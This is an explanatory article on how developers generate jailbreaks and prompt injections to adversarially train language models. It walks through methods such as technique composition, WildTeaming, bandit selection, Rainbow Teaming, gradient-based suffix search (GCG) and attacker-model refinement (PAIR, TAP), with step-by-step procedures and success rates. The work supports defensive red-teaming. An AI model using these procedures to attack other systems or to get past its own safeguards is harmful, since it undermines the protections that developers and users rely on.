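# Generating synthetic jailbreaks and adversarial inputs to train AI models before release

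## Background: jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial training

Developers train large language models to decline some requests and to take instructions only from people entitled to give them. Adversarial inputs are texts that people or programs write to defeat this training. Since about 2022, developers have used language models to write such inputs in large numbers before a release, at first to find weaknesses and later also to train the model to resist them. The method combines the older practices of red teaming, which comes from military planning and computer security, and adversarial training, which researchers developed mostly on image classifiers.

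### The attacks

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a company trains a homework tutor never to give finished answers. A pupil asks for the answer to question 7, and the tutor refuses. The pupil then asks for a scene from a play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the tutor writes the scene, including the answer. The plain request is the seed request. The play is a technique, a reusable way of disguising or framing a seed request, and it would work equally well for question 8.

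A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. In a direct prompt injection, the user supplies the text. For example, an operator sets up a model to translate whatever users type into French, and a user types a sentence telling it to forget the translation and write a limerick. If the model writes the limerick, the user has overridden the operator. In an indirect prompt injection, the text is in a web page, a file or a tool result. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a bread recipe, and the page contains a line, which the user may never have seen, telling AI systems to praise one brand of flour. The injection succeeds if the summary praises that flour.

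The categories partly overlap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injections together as attacks by the system's main user. It treats indirect injections separately because a third party carries them out, often at that user's expense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they defeat the intentions of the model designer (a jailbreak) or the user (a prompt injection). The difference matters a good deal for training. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognise what a request is really for, but an injected instruction like the line about flour may ask for nothing forbidden and be wrong only because of where it appears.

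Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries address this problem in databases by keeping commands separate from data, but language models have no equally firm separation.

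### Access and attempts

Red teaming, in the same taxonomy, is a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by attacking it. It needs a threat model, which defines what the attacker controls and knows, and what counts as success. For example, a threat model for an indirect injection might specify that the attacker can edit the body of one email, does not know which model reads the mailbox, and succeeds if the assistant adds a fictitious meeting to the calendar.

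Knowledge of the target model (the model under attack) comes in three grades in Nasr and colleagues' scheme:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. The attacker can watch its internal states and compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would raise or lower any chosen output.
- With output scores, the attacker sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). These show whether a new wording has brought the forbidden answer closer, even while the model still refuses.
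- With text only, the attacker sees the finished reply and nothing else.

A member of the public who uses a chat service usually sees only text, while the developer has full access to the model. This access helps the developer find attacks first, but the advantage is smaller than it looks because attacks found on a model with published weights can also work on a closed one, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. Nasr and colleagues also assume that attackers have a large computing budget at every level of access. They would not consider a defence secure in the way cryptography is if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

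The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of test cases within a stated number of attempts, in which the attack works. The number of attempts has to be stated because it can change the answer completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 per cent after ten attempts, about 63 per cent after 100, and more than 99 per cent after 500. A developer could therefore truthfully report an attack success rate of 1 per cent for a model that anyone can break with a simple script that keeps trying.

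Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Suppose that half the test cases yield 2 per cent of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only about 43 per cent of the cases, and will never break more than 50 per cent. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, does better than the formula predicts. Success rates also depend on whether they count attempts or scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), on an attacker model of that name, gives a success rate of 0.05 per cent of attempts in one test and 84 per cent of scenarios in another. The tests also used different target models and different kinds of injection, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. Any such test gives a lower bound at best, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations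 may understate what people with more time, money or luck could do.

### The min-max formula

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it behaves properly when attacked. Its standard mathematical form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked with image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

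Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution they are drawn from. The classifier has weights θ, and its loss *L* grows as its answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set 𝒮 to the image.

In the formula, the inner maximum over δ is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues ran this search with projected gradient descent. The algorithm starts from a random point near the image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the permitted set if necessary, and repeats. The outer minimum over θ is the defence, which adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the altered images correctly. Training alternates between the two, with a fresh search each time, because updating the weights changes which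 inputs are the worst.

If the outer minimisation drives the loss close to zero for the worst δ in 𝒮, no permitted attack can fool the classifier, not even one that nobody has tried. This guarantee depends on the inner search finding the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had no proof that their search did, but they had evidence from restarting it at 100,000 random points around an image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

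On handwritten digits, a network with ordinary training correctly labelled 99.2 per cent of clean images but only 6.4 per cent after a simple one-step attack. An adversarially trained network correctly labelled 98.8 per cent of clean images and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack tested. Accuracy was lower on small colour photographs, where the adversarially trained network scored 87.3 per cent on clean images and 45.8 per cent under attack. A network trained only on clean photographs scored 95.2 per cent on clean images.

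They also found that the protection did not extend far beyond the attacks used in training. When they trained with the one-step attack instead of the full search, and allowed large changes, the network learned the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces and showed no robustness against the full search. The digit classifier's resistance also fell sharply when the test allowed changes slightly larger than those in training.

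### Why text is harder

Carried over to a language model, the formula might read

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{a\in A(g)}J\big(g,\,f_\theta(a)\big)\Big]$$

where *g* is a seed request, *A*(*g*) the set of all texts that pursue it, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*) the target model's reply to the text *a*, and *J* the score from a judge, a program or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. Nearly every symbol is now a problem.

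Searching for adversarial inputs is harder in text than in images because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter or darker, using a gradient to choose the direction. Tokens have no intermediate values, so a gradient method has to compute a direction in the continuous space in which the model represents tokens and then move to a real token, which may be far away. Small changes of wording can also change the model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable for these reasons. They note that one well-known method takes 500 steps to tune a 20-token suffix, with 512 queries to the target model at each step, for a total of 256,000 queries.

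The other obstacle, probably the more fundamental one, is defining the permitted set. For images, 𝒮 can be a small box around the original, within which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. Every image in the box looks much the same to a person, so the correct label stays the same. Text has no simple distance measure that preserves meaning in this way. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while translating it into another language changes every word and leaves the request intact. *A*(*g*) therefore contains the play about the teacher, the same play in Welsh, and a great many framings that nobody has thought of. Without a boundary, stray candidates can't be pulled back into the permitted set, and a low loss on the attacks used in training doesn't guarantee a low loss on other attacks.

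In adversarial training on text, a model can also trivially defeat every attack by refusing every request. An image classifier has no such shortcut, because it must still label both altered and unaltered images correctly. Training on text attacks therefore needs to include harmless requests to discourage over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

### From hand-written to generated attacks

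Before 2022, people wrote most tests of this kind by hand or by filling in handwritten templates. This was expensive and missed some failures. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but had to withdraw it in 2016 after users provoked it into racist and sexual posts.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used an attacker model to write test questions for a target chatbot. Both were Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, given different prompts. A classifier with 1.4 billion parameters then estimated the probability that each of the chatbot's answers was offensive.

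In the simplest version, the researchers gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They collected half a million distinct questions, of which 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply. Only 2.3 per cent of the questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36 per cent of 2,598 questions from paid human adversaries.

Perez and colleagues then used these results to get more failures per question:

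- They put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, and weighted the draw so heavily towards successful ones that a question with the top score was about 22,000 times as likely to appear as one with a score of zero. The share of offensive replies rose, and the questions stayed about as varied as before.
- They fine-tuned the attacker model on the questions that had worked. The share of offensive replies was similar to that of the weighted draw, with less variety.
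- They trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for offensive replies and a penalty for drifting away from the model it had started as. With a weak penalty, more than 40 per cent of the questions succeeded.

However, 78 per cent of the questions in the last result contained the word "invisible". The attacker model had found one successful theme, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and kept repeating it. This tendency to repeat one successful kind of attack is called mode collapse. A somewhat stronger penalty gave questions about as difficult and varied as the human ones, with variety measured by how many word sequences a question shared with the others. Neither the generated sets nor the human set was better on both difficulty and variety.

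The generated questions found failures that the human adversaries had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the human dialogues. The method also adapted easily to other harms, since a few lines of code could replace the classifier. A check for 13 consecutive words from the training data found 1,709 leaks among the half million replies, and a search for phone number patterns found matches in 3,206 of 100,000 replies.

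These were not jailbreaks in the sense above, because the chatbot had been prompted to behave well but not trained to refuse. That is presumably why ordinary questions worked so often. Every count also depends on the classifier, and Perez and colleagues say that a flawed one will miss whole kinds of failure. They also expected the attacker model's biases to narrow its choice of topics, and offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

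OpenAI has used outside human red teamers since its image generator DALL-E 2, in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Later in 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's red teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They also found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while other models showed no such trend. As failures get rarer, finding each one takes more attempts, and automation looks more attractive. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using automated red teaming, driven by reinforcement learning, to find and patch flaws in a browser agent. In 2026 OpenAI added that human red teaming cannot supply attacks in the volume and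 diversity that training needs.

It is less clear whether generated attacks are also better than human ones. On image classifiers, algorithms that need little compute beat any human. On language models, Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that expert humans still routinely outperformed automated methods. OpenAI has since reported that its own attacker model did much better than human testers at indirect prompt injection, though OpenAI was measuring its own system.

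Developers now repeat the steps that Perez and colleagues used in a loop. They start from a list of seed requests and have a program or an attacker model turn each one into many attacks. A judge checks whether each attack worked and still asks for the same thing as its seed request. The developers then train the target model, or a separate filter that screens its inputs and outputs, to respond properly to the attacks that passed the check. They mix in harmless requests to limit over-refusal. They test the result on attacks kept out of training, because a good score on familiar attacks may mostly reflect memorization. They carry any attacks that still work into the next round and search for attacks again on the updated model.

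## Composing attack variants from written rules and lists of techniques

The simplest way for a developer to produce attacks in bulk is to write a list of seed requests and a list of techniques, apply the techniques to the requests, and then vary the surface form of the results. This requires neither a search nor a trained attacker model. The target can again be the homework tutor from the previous section, which must never give finished answers.

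### From one request to thousands

The seed request asks for the answer to question 7. A program or a language model can expand it in five steps:

1. Technique: the request becomes a scene from a play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud.
2. Language: the request for the scene goes into Welsh, or half of it does.
3. Wording: the play becomes a radio sketch, and the teacher recites the key instead of reading it.
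4. Length: one version is a single sentence, while another spends two pages on the classroom and the teacher's career before it comes to the key.
5. Turns: one version asks for everything at once, while another asks for the characters in a first message, the setting in a second and the teacher's speech in a third.

Combining ten seed requests with 20 techniques, five languages, three wordings, three lengths and two turn formats gives 18,000 attacks, but only 200 distinct pairings of request and technique. The other attacks are surface variants, though these can still matter. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 refused a set of harmful requests but engaged with them after they were translated into a low-resource language.

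Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of 912 techniques to each of 125 seed requests, producing 114,000 attacks. They took the seeds from an existing collection, but a developer can also have a model write them, for instance from a constitution that states what the system may and may not help with.

### Techniques as programs

Some techniques are exact rules. Code can reverse the letters of a request, and it will do so in the same way every time. Turning the request into a play takes a language model, which will write a different play on each run. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, designed a small programming language that treats both as the same kind of object, a function that takes in a text and returns a text. An attack is then a chain of such functions,

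$$p(x)=t_n(\ldots t_2(t_1(x))\ldots),$$

where *x* is the seed request and each *t* is a technique. The order can matter. A program that translates the request into Welsh and then reverses the letters produces a puzzle that a capable model can solve, but if it reverses the letters first, the translator has nothing it can translate. Since the program contains no particular request, a developer can measure its attack success rate over a whole set of them.

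The language is embedded in Python, and its building blocks include encoding, ciphers, translation, persuasive rewriting, personas and fixed templates. Doumbouya and colleagues used a language model to write new programs from these. In each round, the model read 15 example programs and proposed 20 more, and the researchers tested each proposal on five forbidden requests. They added a proposal to the pool of examples if it scored above the pool's average. Choosing examples by their own success, or by the success of programs the model had written after reading them, worked better than choosing them at random.

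This produced 15,891 new attacks on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. An estimated 2,656 had a success rate of 40 per cent or more, and a few exceeded 90 per cent. The estimates are rough. With five test requests, 40 per cent means two successes. If the threshold used these scores, an attack with a true success rate of 20 per cent would have about a one in four chance of meeting it. The judge, GPT-4 with a special prompt, also agreed with the human consensus on only 78 per cent of a labelled sample, and 28 per cent of the replies it called harmful were not.

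The method works much better when the model can use a list of techniques that people have already written down. The language has two generic building blocks, one for arbitrary templates and one for arbitrary Python code, which together can express any transformation of text. When Doumbouya and colleagues restricted the model to these two, success rates fell significantly, even though the model could in principle have used them to reinvent every technique on the list.

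### Techniques from real conversations

A developer therefore needs a good list of techniques. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, took theirs from people who had tried to get round chatbots' refusals of their own accord. The researchers started with two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept single-turn exchanges in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the user's message or the reply. They then sent each user's message to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer.

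The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 techniques by hand. GPT-4 then went through every message in the set, extracting the plain request and listing the known and new techniques used around it. For each new technique, it also gave a definition and the passage where the technique occurred. In the tutor's case, it would have separated the request for the answer to question 7 from the play. Some techniques, such as wrapping a request in humour or putting a content warning in front of it, had not been systematically documented before.

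This gave 105,438 items, or about six per message. Many were the same technique under different names, so the researchers converted each definition into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then merged definitions whose embeddings were close enough, which left 5,688 clusters.

Later accounts give different totals. Zymet and colleagues count 13,311 techniques in the released data, presumably because fewer similar techniques were merged in that list, while Hossain and colleagues extracted 912 from the same source. The total depends on how different two descriptions must be to count as separate techniques, so none of these figures is an objective count of the ways to attack a model.

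To compose an attack, WildTeaming picks several techniques at random and asks a language model to use them to rewrite a seed request. One classifier then rejects rewrites that have strayed from the request, and another rejects those that have become harmless. For example, a request for a play about the tutor's answer key might become a request for a play about the history of examinations, which the tutor should agree to write. After a rejection, WildTeaming picks new techniques and tries again.

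On 159 test requests, WildTeaming was about as good as PAIR at finding one successful attack. PAIR is a method in which an attacker model keeps revising an attack in response to the target model's replies. Against GPT-4, for example, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9 per cent of the requests and PAIR on 78.6 per cent. WildTeaming did better when Jiang and colleagues asked for up to five attacks with different meanings on the same request, within 30 attempts. Averaged over one to five attacks, the success rates were 60.1 per cent for WildTeaming and 44.9 per cent for PAIR. Every WildTeaming attack in this test included one technique that PAIR also uses. In a smaller comparison on another model, WildTeaming kept most of its advantage without that technique.

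### Training on attacks and harmless lookalikes

Jiang and colleagues used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, an open dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses for a model to imitate. It has four parts, and the examples of them given here come from the tutor rather than the dataset.

| Kind of query | Pairs | Placeholder example | Response to imitate |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | Asks for the answer to question 7 | Refusal |
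| Plain, harmless | 50,050 | Asks how teachers write answer keys | Help |
| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | Asks for a play in which a teacher reads out the answer to question 7 | Refusal |
| Disguised, harmless | 78,706 | Asks for a play in which a teacher reads out the date of the exam | Help |

GPT-4 wrote the plain queries. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk, and the harmless ones either share keywords with harmful requests or discuss sensitive subjects innocently. WildTeaming then disguised queries of both kinds, using two to seven techniques on each harmful one. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. For each disguised harmful query, the researchers reused the refusal GPT-3.5 had written for the plain version, so the model being trained learns to respond to the underlying request and ignore the disguise.

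They tested the dataset on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The training mixture combined 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and 50,000 examples from each part of WildJailbreak. They also trained versions without some of these parts. The table gives the percentage of harmful queries that drew a harmful answer and the percentage of disguised harmless queries that the model refused.

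| Safety data added | Plain harmful, answered | Disguised harmful, answered | Disguised harmless, refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain queries only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Disguised queries only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful queries only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |

A model trained only on plain queries still answered most of the disguised harmful ones. A model trained only on disguised queries still answered some plain harmful ones, which is perhaps more surprising, since plain requests look like the easier case. When the training data included no harmless lookalikes, the model refused more than half of the harmless disguised queries, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse.

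General ability hardly changed. One measure of chat quality rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and another fell from 75.9 to 74.6. Training on 2,000 safety examples helped a good deal, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general ones, for the model to respond properly more than 95 per cent of the time.

The 1.7 per cent is the least informative figure in the table, because WildTeaming produced both the training attacks and the test attacks. On a separate collection of handwritten jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 66.0 to 14.0 per cent. That is a large improvement, but 14.0 per cent is still about eight times the rate on the dataset's own attacks. The over-refusal figures come from only 250 harmless queries, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.6 per cent is two queries.

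### Choosing among trillions of combinations

WildTeaming draws its combinations at random, and there are far too many to try them all. With the counts that Zymet and colleagues use, one of 50,500 requests and an ordered pair of techniques from a list of 13,311 give

$$50{,}500\times 13{,}311^2\approx 8.9\times 10^{12},$$

or about 8.9 trillion combinations. (Jiang and colleagues put the number of requests at 50,050, which gives the same rounded total.) A run of 10,000 trials therefore samples about one combination in 900 million. If the order of the two techniques makes no difference, the total halves, which hardly helps.

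A random draw also learns nothing from its results. If the tutor gives way to plays again and again but never to poems, random composition will go on trying both equally often. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random draw with a contextual bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to discover, using a description of each option to guess the payoffs of similar ones. They call the method Adaptive Instruction Composition. Each trial runs as follows:

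1. The program draws 500 candidate combinations at random. In the main experiments each consists of one request and one technique.
2. It converts each request and each technique into an embedding of ten numbers, so that 20 numbers describe a candidate.
3. A very small neural network, with 2,201 weights, estimates each candidate's chance of success, μ, and a variance, σ², which is larger where the network has seen few similar candidates.
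4. For each candidate, the program draws a random score from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It selects the candidate with the highest score.
5. An attacker model writes an attack from the selected combination, the target model replies, and a judge returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The network adjusts its weights accordingly. If the attack worked, the program bars that exact combination from later trials.

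Step 4 balances using what has worked with exploring what might. Suppose the network estimates a success rate of 0.5 for plays, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for radio sketches, which it has hardly seen, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The sketch will score higher in about a quarter of draws. If further trials reduce its standard deviation to 0.05 without raising its estimate, it will score higher in only about one draw in 400.

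One setting controls how wide these distributions are. The researchers compared a "subtle" version, which explores more, with an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. The table shows the attack success rate over 10,000 trials and, in brackets, the number of distinct requests among the successful attacks.

| Target model | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
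| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the method more than doubled the success rate against all three models. Only the aggressive version did so, and much of its gain came from repeating requests. Its 4,500 successful attacks on Llama-3-70B used only 1,052 different requests, while the random draw's 876 successes used 864. Against Mistral-7B, the requests in its successful attacks also grew steadily more alike during the run. The techniques stayed varied, which Zymet and colleagues take as a sign that the models guard against certain subjects more than against certain techniques. The subtle version looks more useful for building a training set, since it found more distinct requests than either of the others and its attacks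 were about as varied as random ones.

The bandit's training against one model also helped it attack another. After training against Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4 per cent of trials against Llama-3-70B without further training, nearly three times the random rate.

The researchers also report success on 100 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, against Mistral-7B, and on 93.4 per cent against Llama-3-70B. They allowed up to 150 attempts per request, after 10,000 trials of pre-training against the same target model. If attempts were independent, a method that worked only 1.8 per cent of the time would also reach 93.4 per cent in 150 attempts. The best competing method scored 97.6 and 67.2 per cent, according to figures the researchers took from an earlier publication. The comparison left out random composition, so it cannot show how much the bandit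 contributed. A run of 10,000 trials took 70 to 120 hours of graphics processor time. All three target models had published weights.

### Spreading attacks over a grid

The aggressive bandit drifted towards a few subjects because nothing in its reward encouraged variety. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) built variety into the method by using a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, and searching for the best attack for each of the 100 cells.

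A small grid for the tutor might have rows for homework answers, exam answers and other pupils' marks, and columns for role-play, translation and misspelling. The program first picks an existing attack at random, such as the play about question 7, from the cell for homework answers and role-play. It then picks a cell to improve, preferring cells whose current attacks are weak. If that cell is exam answers and misspelling, a language model rewrites the play to ask about the exam, then misspells words in the result. The target model replies to the new attack, and a judge compares this reply with the reply to the attack already in the cell. The program keeps the attack that drew the worse reply and discards the other.

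Borrowing from other cells makes the search more effective. The method did better than a version that wrote every attack from scratch and one that only revised attacks within their own cells. After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the attacks in the grid worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

That figure counts any unsafe reply as a success. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a stricter test with 1,000 generated attacks aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours, giving each attack four chances. One judge counted 66 successes and another counted eight. A grid full of successful attacks may therefore contain many that produce some unsafe reply but few that produce the specific one an attacker wants.

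The researchers then used the attacks for training. They filled 15 grids with attacks against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained it to refuse the attacks from 12 grids, and tested it on the 300 attacks from the other three. The success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. Those 300 attacks were a static set, developed against the model before this training. When the researchers ran the whole method again on the trained model, the new attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time. This adaptive run used the same 100 cells and ten styles, but it found weaknesses that remained after training.

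### What recombination misses

All these methods depend on their lists, and translating or rewording attacks cannot add a technique that a list lacks. Rainbow Teaming's categories stay fixed throughout a run. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections of conversations may not contain everything that real users try, and that attacks written by language models do not fully resemble human ones. The bandit searched WildJailbreak's combinations more efficiently, but as Help Net Security points out, it found only categories of attack that the dataset's creators had already documented. A closed list is less limiting if strong new attacks often recombine known mechanisms, as Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *RedDarwin*.

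The other weakness is near-duplicates, which make a collection look larger than it is. The 105,438 items that GPT-4 found in real conversations formed only about one cluster for every 18 items. In the set of 114,000 attacks from Hossain and colleagues, each seed request appears 912 times. Rainbow Teaming also tends to fill its grid with near-copies, since a prompt that works in one cell often works in others with hardly any change. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues discard any new attack that shares too much wording with its parent, the attack it came from, which removes about 24 per cent of new attacks. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but shared wording across the grid rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a measure where 1 would mean identical texts. The filter compares an attack only with its parent, so two similar attacks with different parents can both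 get through.

Near-duplicates waste training time and can make test results misleading. If a developer randomly splits 18,000 variants of the tutor's requests into a training set and a test set, almost every test attack will have a near-duplicate in the training set, perhaps the same play with a different title. A low attack success rate would then show mainly that the model recognises plays. To test whether the model can resist a technique it has never seen, the developer has to keep every version of that technique out of training.

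## Searching for inputs that defeat a given model

Attacks composed from a list are not aimed at any particular model, and many will fail. A developer can instead start from the target model's behaviour and keep changing an input until it works. Nasr and colleagues describe such methods as a loop with four steps: propose candidates, score them on the target, select the best, and update whatever produces the next proposals. An attacker model targeting the homework tutor might write eight versions of the play about question 7. A judge scores the tutor's replies by how close they come to giving the answer, and the attacker model then writes variations on the two versions that scored highest.

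The bandit and the grid in the previous section worked roughly like this, but they searched over fixed lists. Other methods can change any word of the input, which gives them far more to search through and makes the score more important. If the score records only success or failure and every candidate fails, all candidates score the same and the search becomes random. Each family of methods has its own way of measuring how close a failed candidate came to succeeding.

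### Replacing tokens with the help of gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, needs white-box access. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the forbidden request as it was and added a suffix of 20 tokens. The search aims for a reply that opens by agreeing and repeating the request, because a model that has begun like this tends to carry on. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *t* the desired opening, the loss is

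$$L(s)=-\log p_\theta(t\mid x,s),$$

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. This measures progress even while the model still refuses. The opening has to repeat the request, because otherwise a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless could also score well.

Each step of the search runs as follows:

1. The program computes a gradient at each of the 20 positions. This estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
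2. It keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each position. That gives 5,120 possible new suffixes, each differing from the current one in a single token.
3. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the target model on each and computes the actual loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again.

Step 3 is necessary because a gradient predicts the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large one.

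When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded on 56 of 100 requests against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Surprisingly, a single suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests together worked on 84 of 100 new requests. AutoPrompt, an older method, is almost identical, but at each step it picks one position in the suffix in advance instead of considering all 20. With the same number of evaluations, its shared suffix worked on only 35 of the new requests.

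The suffixes look like random fragments of words and punctuation. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tree of Attacks* that this makes them easy to detect with a filter that measures how improbable a text is.

### What a million suffixes would cost

GCG's standard run has 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations per suffix. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token. If the model has 7 billion weights, and the request, suffix and opening come to 80 tokens, the run takes about 2.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. A processor that sustains 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would need about 16 minutes.

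That is not much computing time for a researcher who wants to show that a model has a weakness, but a developer who wants a million training examples would need about 30 processor-years, or 11 days on 1,000 processors. A model with 70 billion weights would take ten times as long. Some runs could stop early, but others would fail and yield nothing. The suffixes also go out of date, because training changes the weights they exploit.

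Sharing suffixes between requests takes much less computation. Optimising one suffix on 25 requests takes at most 25 times as many evaluations as optimising it on one, or 6.4 million, and the developer can then attach it to a million requests. But this is an extreme case of the near-duplicate problem, because all million examples would end in the same 20 tokens and the model could learn to refuse whenever they appear.

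### Rewriting by an attacker model

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, needs only the target model's text replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which an attacker model receives the goal and a set of instructions based on role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. The attacker model writes an attack, and the target replies. If a judge finds that the attack failed, the attacker model receives its attempt, the reply and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Each attempt starts a new conversation with the target.

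The tutor's reply helps guide the attacker model's search, partly replacing the gradient used in GCG. If the tutor answers that it cannot reveal the key "even in a story", the attacker model can infer that the tutor recognized the fiction as an attempt to get the key, and try something else.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations in parallel for each request, with at most three attempts in each, which limited PAIR to 90 queries. That is about 2,800 times fewer than GCG's evaluations, but a GCG evaluation is only one pass over a short text, while a PAIR query produces a reply of up to 150 tokens and also requires calls to the attacker model and the judge. Still, a successful attack on Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three US cents, or under $30,000 for a million successful attacks.

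Finding a training example takes more queries as the model improves, and the published averages understate the increase. PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 requests against Vicuna, 48 against GPT-4 and four against Llama 2, with an average of 10, 23.7 and 56 queries per success, respectively. These averages leave out the failures, each of which used all 90 queries. With the failures included, PAIR used about 22 queries per success on Vicuna, 121 on GPT-4 and 2,200 on Llama 2.

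Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, spends its queries more selectively. PAIR follows separate lines of attempts, but TAP lets each line branch:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of each current attack.
2. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, before they cost a query.
3. The target replies to the rest, and the evaluator scores the replies.
4. If none succeeded, TAP keeps the highest-scoring attacks and branches again from them.

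Mehrotra and colleagues report that their method succeeded on 90 per cent of requests against GPT-4, with 28.8 queries on average, compared with 60 per cent and 37.7 queries for PAIR. They also tested the two additions, branching and pruning, separately on GPT-4 Turbo. Removing branching lowered the success rate from 84 to 48 per cent. Removing pruning mainly affected the number of queries, which nearly doubled, while the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method.

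Both methods produce ordinary readable prose, which seems to help the attacks transfer. Chao and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. The table shows the percentage that worked again.

| Method and original target | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR, on GPT-4 | 71 | 2 | 65 | – | 0 | 44 |
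| PAIR, on Vicuna | – | 1 | 52 | 27 | 0 | 25 |
| GCG, on Vicuna | – | 0 | 57 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

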